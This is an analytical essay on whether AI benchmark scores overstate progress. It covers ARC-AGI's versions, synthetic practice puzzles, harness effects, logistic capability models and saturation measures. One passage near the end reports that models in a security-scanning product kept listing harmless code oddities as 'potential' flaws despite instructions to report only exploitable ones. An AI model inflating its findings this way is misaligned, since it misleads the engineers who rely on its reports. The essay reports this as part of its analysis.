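ARC-AGI-2 has public tasks for learning the format, 120 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models, and 120 private tasks for the final scores in the foundation's competition. The semi-private tasks have passed through companies' servers, so they could have leaked. Secrecy alone doesn't stop models from practicing on similar problems, but ARC's tasks were supposed to be unlike anything models could practice on.

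### Making puzzles by the hundred thousand

People soon began to generate practice examples. Re-ARC is a set of handwritten programs, one for each public training task in ARC-AGI-1, that produce unlimited new examples of the task's rule. For the falling cells above, such a program would scatter digits over a grid and let them drop. A model can use these examples to practice the known rules, but the private tasks use other rules.

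The BARC project also produced new rules. People wrote seed programs, and a language model wrote variations on them, according to *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). For instance, a rule that makes cells fall might become one that makes them slide sideways. The model also wrote a program to generate the input grids for each puzzle, because language models couldn't reliably write such complex grids directly.

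NVARC, an Nvidia team, won the 2025 competition by using this idea on a larger scale. Its pipeline combined concepts to generate 266,000 puzzles, of which 103,000 were valid, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports a final training set of 3.26 million samples after augmentation (adding altered copies, such as rotated or recoloured grids). The model also trained briefly on each test task's examples before answering (test-time training).

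The competition's time limit ruled out long chains of reasoning during the test. According to NVIDIA, the team therefore did all the complex reasoning beforehand, while producing synthetic data. The benchmark was meant to make this kind of preparation useless.

It is harder to say how much the synthetic puzzles added. Chollet and colleagues' report includes systems that used much less training data, with these scores in per cent:

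| System | Training data | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | only the puzzle at hand | 76,000 | 20 | 4 |
| TRM | ARC puzzles | 7 million | 45 | 8 |
| NVARC | synthetic and other ARC-style puzzles | 4 billion | – | 24 |

NVARC's model has over 50,000 times as many parameters as CompressARC's, so size could explain much of the gap. The report gives no score for NVARC without its synthetic puzzles.

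The runner-up, the ARChitects, is a more useful comparison. That team replaced its 2024 design with a much better one and scored 16.5%. NVARC built on the older design, added synthetic puzzles, and still won by 7.5 points. The synthetic puzzles probably account for a good part of that lead, although NVARC made other changes too.

Practice can help with a new rule if the rule combines familiar parts. Suppose all rules are built from 200 basic operations, such as dropping cells or mirroring a shape. There are 19,900 ways to choose two of them, and by the coverage formula used earlier for solution patterns, 103,000 random two-step puzzles would include over 99% of these pairs. There are 1.3 million ways to choose three, so 103,000 random three-step puzzles would include less than 8% of them. Three million puzzles would include about 90%.

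The figure of 200 is invented, and real rules don't combine operations at random. But the calculation shows how a secret puzzle can contain little that is new to a model, and why longer rules only delay the problem.

### From near zero to near 100%

The table gives the main scores on the two grid versions. They don't all come from the same set of tasks, and spending limits differed widely.

| Version | Date | Score (%) | Result |
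|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20 | winner of the first competition |
| | 2024 | 55.5 | best result of that year's competition |
| | December 2024 | 75 and 88 | preview of OpenAI's o3, at two levels of spending |
| | November 2026 | 98.5 | GPT-6.2 and several other models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0 | two months after release |
| | November 2025 | 24.0 | NVARC |
| | December 2025 | 37.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
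| | July 2026 | 92.5 | best verified result |
| | September 2026 | 95.0 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own figure |
| | November 2026 | 95.8 | GPT-6.2 |

For years, ARC-AGI-1 seemed to resist practice. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private score was still only 33% before the 2024 competition, even though language models had improved enormously on other tests. Scores rose with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The o3 preview reached 75% at a cost of $200 per task, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Pro got the same score for 49 cents per task.

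In the most recent figures, from ARC Prize's *Results*, several models from different companies are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so this version no longer distinguishes the top models.

### Green is 3

The foundation thinks some of this rise reflects familiarity with ARC. Its staff noticed, while verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct ARC colours for those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data must be well enough represented in the model for it to recognise the format from the grids alone.

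This is good evidence that Google's model had trained on some kind of ARC material, but much weaker evidence that it had trained on synthetic puzzles. ARC's public tasks have been on GitHub since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help anyone work out that the cells are falling. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate, or exactly how much it helped.

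The foundation proposes a likely mechanism that goes beyond this evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model writes new tasks, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. A developer could repeat this millions of times and cover the space of possible tasks densely. The private tasks would remain secret but resemble the practice tasks so closely that the model would have little or nothing to work out during the test. The foundation believes this has happened with both grid versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

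If so, a private score is still an unbiased estimate of how well a model solves ARC puzzles, but it is a poor measure of how well the model handles something new, which the benchmark was built to test. The foundation's remedy is to make the private tasks different in kind from the public ones.

Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on it. Ninety-six tokens leave little room to test hypotheses, so Gemini 3 Pro may have recognised the pattern almost at once. But people also see some rules at a glance, and this is only one task.

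### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions. It has to discover what its actions do and how to win.

The foundation tried to avoid the weaknesses of the earlier versions. Only 25 games are public, compared with 110 semi-private and private ones. The public games are easier, and the others mostly work differently. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

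Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched the human baseline on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

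In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% the same day with another harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, a model retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

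The 99.9% therefore measures the same model under different conditions, and the extra 37 points are not progress over time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on its reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and eventually dropped old moves. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes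 both kinds of score.

Both measurements are useful, but mixing them exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

Higher scores followed in November, when GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from more than one harness, so comparing these scores with the 62.7% requires checking which harness each model used.

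Some harnesses contain human knowledge about the games. One that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, supplies memory rather than strategies.

### Lookalike tasks or a real skill?

On the more sceptical reading, each version fell because developers could make tasks like it. NVARC shows that this works to some extent for grids, and the comparison below suggests that high scores on grids don't always carry over to games:

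| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3 | 2.82 |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice the score of the best commercial model of December 2025, but it can hardly play the games. If the ARC-AGI-2 score measured a general ability to infer rules, the model would probably play them better.

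However, the games also require exploration and memory, and a model could be good at inferring rules but bad at either of these. The squared scoring formula pushes weak results towards zero, and some of the gap could come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore an imperfect control benchmark for ARC-AGI-2, and the results in the table are consistent with shallow generalization but don't prove it.

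There is also good evidence that practice isn't the whole explanation. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% with a program that has the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, at about 38 times the cost per task. The model was the same, so training on more lookalike puzzles can't explain the 23-point gain. Exposure to ARC clearly wasn't enough by itself either. As of March 2026, language models that answer without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, even though the public tasks had been online for years.

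Chollet called the results of models like o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", according to The Decoder. The foundation also concludes in its papers that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to new tasks. It believes this ability made the new kind of overfitting possible, because a model that can adapt a little only needs practice tasks that roughly resemble the test.

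Astra's play is the strongest evidence for a real skill, because memorised moves couldn't produce it on unfamiliar games. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, then used it to plan several moves ahead. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

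Astra might still have learned these habits from thousands of synthetic games. ARC Prize anticipated such training and calls it "domain-specific overfitting". Its official leaderboard is meant for models that haven't been specially prepared for the test, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to check. ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't discuss whether the model was trained this way.

The two readings are also less opposed than they sound. A model that has practised on many games and can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar one has a real skill, wherever it came from. How much that skill matters depends on how unfamiliar the new game can be. ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones, but they use the same grid and the same few controls, and their rules are fixed. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity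 of the real world.

### What the low starting scores mean

Five months after o3 reached 75% on ARC-AGI-1, scores on ARC-AGI-2 stood at 3.0%. By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, a system combining several models had reached 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but no leading model scored even 1% on its games. At least two people had solved every task, so the low scores are good evidence that skill at one version didn't automatically carry over to the next, and that the earlier scores had overstated how general the skill was.

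The low starting scores are weaker evidence that models couldn't reason about anything new. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and revises its benchmarks as models improve, which partly explains the low scores. For ARC-AGI-3, the harness probably lowered scores too, given how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from keeping its memory. The low scores of language models also didn't mean that the games were beyond AI in general, since a small neural network that learned by trial and error had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a 2025 preview competition.

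Scores that start low and climb quickly could have either of two causes. Developers could be generating practice tasks for each new format, or models could be getting better at learning unfamiliar rules while each new version is just hard enough that current models fail. Practice has had the least time to affect the first scores on a new version, though this advantage was limited for ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation had released three of the games eight months before the launch.

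## What can the shape of a growth curve reveal?

Scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI started low and then climbed quickly, as did scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The shape of a growth curve depends partly on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks, so we can't safely infer from a sudden climb that developers found a way to train for the test, or from a slow one that the progress was genuine.

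### A model of a rising score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the link between ability and scores with one equation. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, a single number for how good it is overall, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply the score rises around that point. The slope is high if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them will soon be able to do the rest, and low if they range from very easy to very hard. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1 and gives the curve its S shape.

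Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so the researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated them from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

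The scale has no fixed zero, since adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, and measure everything else relative to that. On this scale, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The equation doesn't include release dates, so the fitting didn't impose the linear trend.

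### The same progress on two benchmarks

Suppose capability rises from 0 to 4 at one unit a year, and two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 2. One has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 3. These are the expected scores in per cent:

| Capability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 |
| Slope 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 95 | 99.8 |

The models improved by the same amount every year, but someone who saw only the steeper benchmark might report that they were stuck for a year, had a breakthrough and then stopped improving. On the other benchmark, progress looks gradual.

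Suppose a developer whose model has a capability of 1 trains it on data resembling the benchmark with slope 1. The data adds as much to the score as one unit of capability would, but doesn't improve the model at anything else useful. The score rises from 27% to 50%, the same gain a year of real progress would have produced. The curve alone can't show whether the gain came from real progress or from training on benchmark-like data.

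The size of a jump isn't a good guide to the amount of gaming either. The same amount of gaming adds 23 points at capability 1 but only 7 at capability 4. On the steeper benchmark, it adds 45 points at capability 1 and almost nothing at capability 4. A lot of gaming can therefore go unnoticed when scores are near a benchmark's ceiling.

Inflation that builds up slowly is harder still to detect. Suppose benchmark-like data accumulates year after year and adds half a unit annually on the benchmark with slope 1. After $t$ years, the expected score is

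$$\sigma(t + 0.5t - 2) = \sigma(1.5t - 2)$$

A clean benchmark with a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of about 1.33 would produce exactly the same curve. Nobody knows a benchmark's true slope in advance, so more data points from the same benchmark wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

### Patterns that do count as evidence

Comparisons between curves are more informative. Several patterns make inflation more likely, although a clean model can produce any of them.

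One possible sign of inflation is a rise on a single benchmark while scores on other tests of the same skill stay flat. Control benchmarks rely on this comparison, but the model may be at a different point on each test's growth curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model that improves from capability 1 to capability 2 gains 23 points on a benchmark of difficulty 2, but only 3 points (from 2% to 5%) on one of difficulty 5, even though the improvement is equally real in both cases. The most useful controls are those on which the model already scores somewhere in the middle.

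A model may also score far above what its other results predict. With the fitted equation, anyone can compare a model's expected score with its actual one. Ho and colleagues found that the predictions explain, on average, 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 results. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-benchVerified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

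The researchers consider this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things, which could mean practising for a benchmark or building a model that is better at programming. They cite a related analysis of nearly the same data, where the main pattern after general capability was strong coding combined with weak vision and maths. Its author called this "Claudiness". A pattern that covers a whole field looks more like a speciality than like one gamed benchmark, though a developer could practise for several coding benchmarks at once. A few of the 1,324 scores will also stand out by chance.

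The logistic curve can produce a widening gap between public and fresh scores without any inflation, so such a gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the fresh items are harder, with a difficulty of 3 rather than 2, and both sets have a slope of 1. As capability rises from 0 to 2, the public score goes from 12% to 50% and the fresh score from 5% to 27%. The gap grows from 7 points to 23, then shrinks as the public score approaches its ceiling.

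Comparing log-odds avoids this problem. The log-odds of a score $s$ are $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which undoes the logistic function. This only works if the two sets have similar slopes. In the example, the public log-odds are 1 above the fresh log-odds at every level of capability. A growing difference would be a real warning sign. On SWE-bench Pro, the gap in log-odds between public and private code was 0.63 for GPT-5 on its high setting and 0.41 for the newer Muse Spark 1.1, which fits the earlier comparison of their percentages.

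A jump soon after someone publishes training data that resembles the benchmark is also suspicious. However, developers tend to produce such data for skills their customers want, and they usually improve those skills in other ways at the same time. New training methods can also cause jumps. In a podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, describes a big spike in GPQA scores around the release of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. He says that some maths benchmarks were completely saturated when o1 came out. GPQA had been public for about a year by then, so its questions could have leaked, but a new training method would explain why scores rose on the maths tests as well.

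Counting these patterns isn't enough, because a model that is really good at coding could show most of them. It would score higher than predicted on coding benchmarks, have flat scores elsewhere, and probably have trained on newly available coding data. But it shouldn't do worse on fresh items that truly match the public ones, so a careful comparison of its scores on the two sets deserves the most weight as evidence of memorised answers. That comparison is still a poor test for shallow generalization, as the MuSR experiments showed.

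### Do secret tests last longer?

If leaked answers were the main reason for rising scores, models should take longer to reach top scores on benchmarks with secret answers. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on 60 text benchmarks. Most came from reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and these benchmarks generally had to appear in at least five reports. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size, question format and whether its answers were public.

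The researchers call a benchmark saturated if its top models are too close to tell apart and their scores are near the highest that seems achievable. To measure this, they compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the difference. The saturation index $S$ is close to 1 when the differences among the top five scores are within the noise, and close to 0 when the scores are well separated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers describe as high or very high saturation.

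The paper found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and it warns benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But the evidence that private benchmarks saturate about as fast as public ones is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private in the paper's latest version. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from about 7% to 93%. Even if secrecy had a large protective effect, this comparison would probably miss it. An earlier version of the paper counted eight private benchmarks, so the result also depends on how one defines "private".

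The index also shows only how tightly the top scores cluster at one moment, not how long they took to get there. The researchers account for age in a joint analysis, but with only four private benchmarks, there isn't much to adjust.

Some of the other results depend on how the researchers calculate the standard error. To keep test size from dominating the index, they treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For MATH-500, this means 22 questions instead of 500. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. With the ordinary standard error it would be about 0.14, which falls in the researchers' "low" category. Their choice has some appeal here, since a difference of five problems out of 500 hardly matters in practice. But the headline figure of 29 saturated benchmarks might be quite different without it.

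The formula also contradicts part of the definition, because it doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench, whose questions are updated regularly, gets an index of 0.99 even though the top models score only about 79% on it. The researchers suggest this is stagnation rather than saturation. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated partly follows from the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same scores.

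If private benchmarks really do saturate as quickly as public ones, that would be good evidence that memorised answers aren't the main cause of rising scores. It would be very little evidence about benchmark-adjacent data, which can raise scores on secret items as well, and we would expect the same pattern if models were just getting better. Akhtar and colleagues lean towards gradual overfitting, in which developers repeatedly optimise for the same fixed test until the top scores converge, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Even the effect of age, which they consider one of the two most consistent, is modest on its own. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

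They also report that expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and name ARC-AGI as an example. ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated too, which weakens that example.

### Curves from different fields

The next table compares benchmarks from four fields. The GPQA Diamond and MATH scores come from Akhtar and colleagues' data, and the figure for Humanity's Last Exam is calculated from the spread and standard error they report. The months are counted from each benchmark's launch to the later score.

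| Field | Benchmark | Launch | First score (%) | Later score (%) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH | March 2021 | 6.9 | 99.2 (2025) | about 50 |
| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5 | 97.6 (September 2026) | 14 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2 | 97.0 (October 2026) | 26 |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20 | 98.5 (November 2026) | 84 |
| | ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0 | 95.8 (November 2026) | 20 |
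| | ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | March 2026 | 0.5 | 62.7 (September 2026) | 6 |
| Knowledge | GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8 | 87.7 (late 2025) | about 24 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | – | about 38 (late 2025) | about 11 |

The first MATH score is GPT-2's on the full test, while the later one is o3's on the 500-problem subset. The first ARC-AGI-1 score is from the 2020 competition, and the first ARC-AGI-2 score is from two months after that test launched.

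Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is mostly unpublished, rose much faster than scores on GPQA Diamond, which is fully public. If gaming were the main driver, scores should have risen fastest on the most exposed benchmarks, so this is some evidence against it. The evidence is limited because the benchmarks started at different times. Newer benchmarks were released when models were already improving quickly, while no method worked on ARC-AGI-1 for its first few years.

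Log-odds allow a fairer comparison of speed than percentages. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose by about 6.6 units of log-odds, or 5.7 a year, and SWE-bench Verified scores by about 4.2, or 1.9 a year. In the logistic model, the annual rate is the slope multiplied by the annual growth in capability (plus any growth in inflation). So maths ability may have grown three times as fast as coding ability, or Tier 4's curve may be three times as steep. The second explanation is plausible because all Tier 4 problems come from the top difficulty level, while SWE-bench's repair tasks range from trivial fixes to much longer jobs. Faulty tests may also have held back the coding scores. Log-odds are also very uncertain at the top of the scale, where one more wrong answer on Tier 4's 43 problems would lower its log-odds by about 0.7.

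GPQA Diamond's first score, 38.8%, is less impressive than it looks. The questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and a model that knew the answers to 18% of the questions and guessed the rest would be expected to score about 38.8%. By late 2025, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, close enough together for an index of at least 0.8. Burnham also dates GPQA's saturation to that winter. He credits the effort put into the benchmark for why it lasted so long, since specialists checked how hard each question was for people from other fields.

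On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the top five models in late 2025 were spread over 11.4 points, from roughly 26% to 38%, and the index was only 0.22. This shows that the exam still separated the best models well. It doesn't show that the exam resists gaming, because a score of 38% is just lower on the curve. In the logistic model, a harder benchmark follows the same curve as an easier one, only later. A given amount of inflation adds the most points in the middle of the curve, so a rapid rise from there would not be surprising, whether it came from learning or practice.

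Selection makes all these curves look more alike than they otherwise would. Most benchmark builders, like the ARC Prize Foundation, want tests that current models fail, and developers and journalists lose interest in tests on which scores don't improve. The benchmarks that keep their attention are therefore those that were slightly too hard for models at release but that later models passed.

### Percentages have no natural unit

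Growth rates are also hard to compare because ten percentage points can represent different gains in ability, even within one benchmark. Suppose a coding benchmark has 20 tasks that take a programmer a few minutes, 60 that take an hour and 20 that take a day. If one model masters the short tasks, the next also masters the medium ones and a third masters all of them, scores go from 20% to 80% to 100%. If another builder chose 60 short tasks, 20 medium ones and 20 long ones, the same three models would score 60%, 80% and 100%.

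The second model looks like a huge leap on the first benchmark and a small step after a strong start on the other. This difference comes from the builder's choice of tasks, so neither curve can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A score of 50% also doesn't mean that a model is halfway to being able to do a programmer's job. A higher score is still decent evidence that one model is better than another at such tasks, but it doesn't show how much better.

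Some measures have more natural units. Tom Adamczewski, a colleague of Burnham's at Epoch AI, has developed MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program from its documentation. The model can run the original to check how it behaves but can't see its code. The programs can range from ten lines of code to millions, so results can be reported as the size of the largest program a model can rebuild. When Adamczewski discussed the project, the largest program that models could definitely rebuild had about 16,000 lines. He guessed, very tentatively, that rebuilding it would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Lines of code are a unit that exists outside the test, although doubling their number doesn't necessarily double the difficulty.

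MirrorCode also shows how hard it is to choose a starting point. Adamczewski intended it to be very difficult, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release.

The logistic model puts different benchmarks on a common scale by assuming how scores relate to capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. That might be right, but the last few tasks could be much harder than the formula implies, or need only a minor fix. Other S-shaped curves might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently, so the order of the models is much more robust than the distances between them.

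### What a combined index can correct

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to regularly updated results and converts them to a more convenient scale, on which GPT-5 scores about 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the recent trend has been steady, at least on this scale. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 20% more capable than one with 125.

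The evidence for the speed-up is weaker than the precise figures make it look. Ho and colleagues also found a bend in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The rise of reasoning models later that year makes a real speed-up plausible, but a sharp increase in benchmark-like training data would bend the line in the same way.

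An index does protect against some kinds of inflation. To see which, split the inflation of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ into three parts:

$$I_{mb} = u_m + v_b + w_{mb}$$

Here $u_m$ is what the model gains on every benchmark, $v_b$ is what every model gains on this benchmark, and $w_{mb}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. Adding this to the logistic model gives

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[(C_m + u_m) - (D_b - v_b) + w_{mb}]\big)$$

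In the fit, adding $u_m$ to $C_m$ has the same effect as a higher capability, and subtracting $v_b$ from $D_b$ has the same effect as an easier benchmark. Only $w_{mb}$ shows up as a gap between the predicted and actual scores.

Suppose an index estimates a model's capability from ten similar benchmarks, and one of the scores is inflated by one unit. The estimate rises by only about a tenth of a unit, and the inflated score stands out. If all ten scores are inflated by one unit, the estimate rises by a full unit and no score looks unusual. An index therefore dilutes the effect of a single gamed benchmark, but it can't correct for developers who train their models to do well on all the popular ones.

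Inflation affects the growth rate less than the level. If scores were inflated by the same amount in every generation of models, the inflation would cancel out when comparing one year with the next. But inflation that increases over time makes progress look faster than it is. For example, real progress of 10 points a year plus inflation that grows by 4 or 5 points a year would look just like the observed trend. Those numbers are invented, and the index provides no way to tell whether inflation grows by zero points a year or ten.

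Adding a new benchmark may not correct an inflated rating, because the index has to estimate the benchmark's slope and difficulty from the same scores. Suppose an older model has a capability of 1, and a newer one has a capability of 2 but is rated 3. On a new benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, they score 27% and 50%. If the newer model's rating were right, it would have scored 73%. But a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 3 would predict the observed scores of 27% and 50% for models rated 1 and 3. The index therefore overestimates the benchmark's difficulty and underestimates its slope, and the newer model's rating stays inflated.

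A third model with a real capability of 3 and no inflation would break the tie. It would score 73% on the new benchmark, but the index would predict 50%, the same as for the other model with its rating. So new benchmarks can reveal inflation if some models' scores are more inflated than others. If all the leading developers train on similar data, there may be no less-inflated model to compare with.

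The choice of benchmarks also affects the curve. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards fields like maths and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight. Developers can easily generate practice problems in maths and reasoning, so an index built from such benchmarks could grow faster than general ability even if every gain were real. The researchers excluded some systems tuned for a single test, such as special agent programs for SWE-bench Verified, but this can't remove models whose training data covers many tests unnoticed.

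They suggest that others could apply the method to benchmarks they trust more. For example, someone could compare an index based only on recently written questions with one based on old public tests. If both rose at the same rate, memorised answers would be an unlikely explanation for much of the growth, but practice on similar problems could still explain it, because that would raise both.

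## Does evidence outside benchmarks show the same progress?

If training data inflates scores on all the popular benchmarks, an index built from them won't reveal it. Using the models for work provides another kind of evidence, since a customer's private code has no answer key for a model to learn. This evidence is messier than test scores, and it has changed a lot since early 2025.

### A security scanner that stopped improving

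In June 2024, Dean Valentine and three friends set out to build a tool that uses language models to read customers' code and look for security flaws, which is part of the work of penetration testers. *On Recent AI Model Progress* (Valentine, 2025) reports that switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the product so much that the company's own tests began to saturate. The team then tried nearly every major release. Two later Claude versions helped slightly, the second even less than the first. No other model, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, made a significant difference.

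Founders of other AI startups told Valentine similar stories. His essay appeared in March 2025 and spread widely after he reposted it on the forum LessWrong, as Romero (2025) recounts in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*.

Valentine guesses that cheating by the developers explains some of the gains but not all of them. He writes that almost every benchmark in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had a public test set, and that nobody has ever been sued for training on one.

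Valentine also suspects that benchmarks are too much like exams. An IQ score helps predict how a person will do at work, partly because people don't train for IQ tests and the brain didn't evolve to pass them. Language models, however, are trained for tests and designed to pass them. He offers to bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam will still be unemployable as a software engineer.

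His last explanation is that the models tend to write what sounds clever. The company told them to report only flaws that attackers could exploit in a live service, but they kept listing harmless oddities as "potential" problems. Such false alarms can cancel out a real improvement. Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 functions, of which 20 contain a real flaw. One model finds 15 of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound functions, or about 200 of them, so only 7% of its reports are real. A better model finds 18 flaws but raises just as many false alarms, so 8% of its reports are real, a difference an overworked security engineer would hardly notice.

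So a product can fail to improve even when the models behind it get better and nobody has gamed anything. Another team developing security tools reported the same disappointment on LessWrong, but wasn't sure whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or just needed different prompts.

### What the laboratories' employees said

In a reply on LessWrong, Byrnes pointed to tests by Kagi, a subscription search engine that keeps its questions offline. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69% and GPT-4o 48%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Byrnes took this as evidence that models were getting better at self-contained questions of all kinds, and thought it more likely that benchmarks fail to track usefulness. The percentages fit a test of about 62 questions, so the 21-point gap between the two OpenAI models is probably real, but the gap between the two Claude models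 is about six questions and could be chance.

In the same discussion as Byrnes's comment, a Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company takes cheating very seriously and has several safeguards against training on test data. The employee added that leaks are hard to prevent completely because papers and blog posts quote test questions without marking them, so some benchmarks might well be contaminated by accident.

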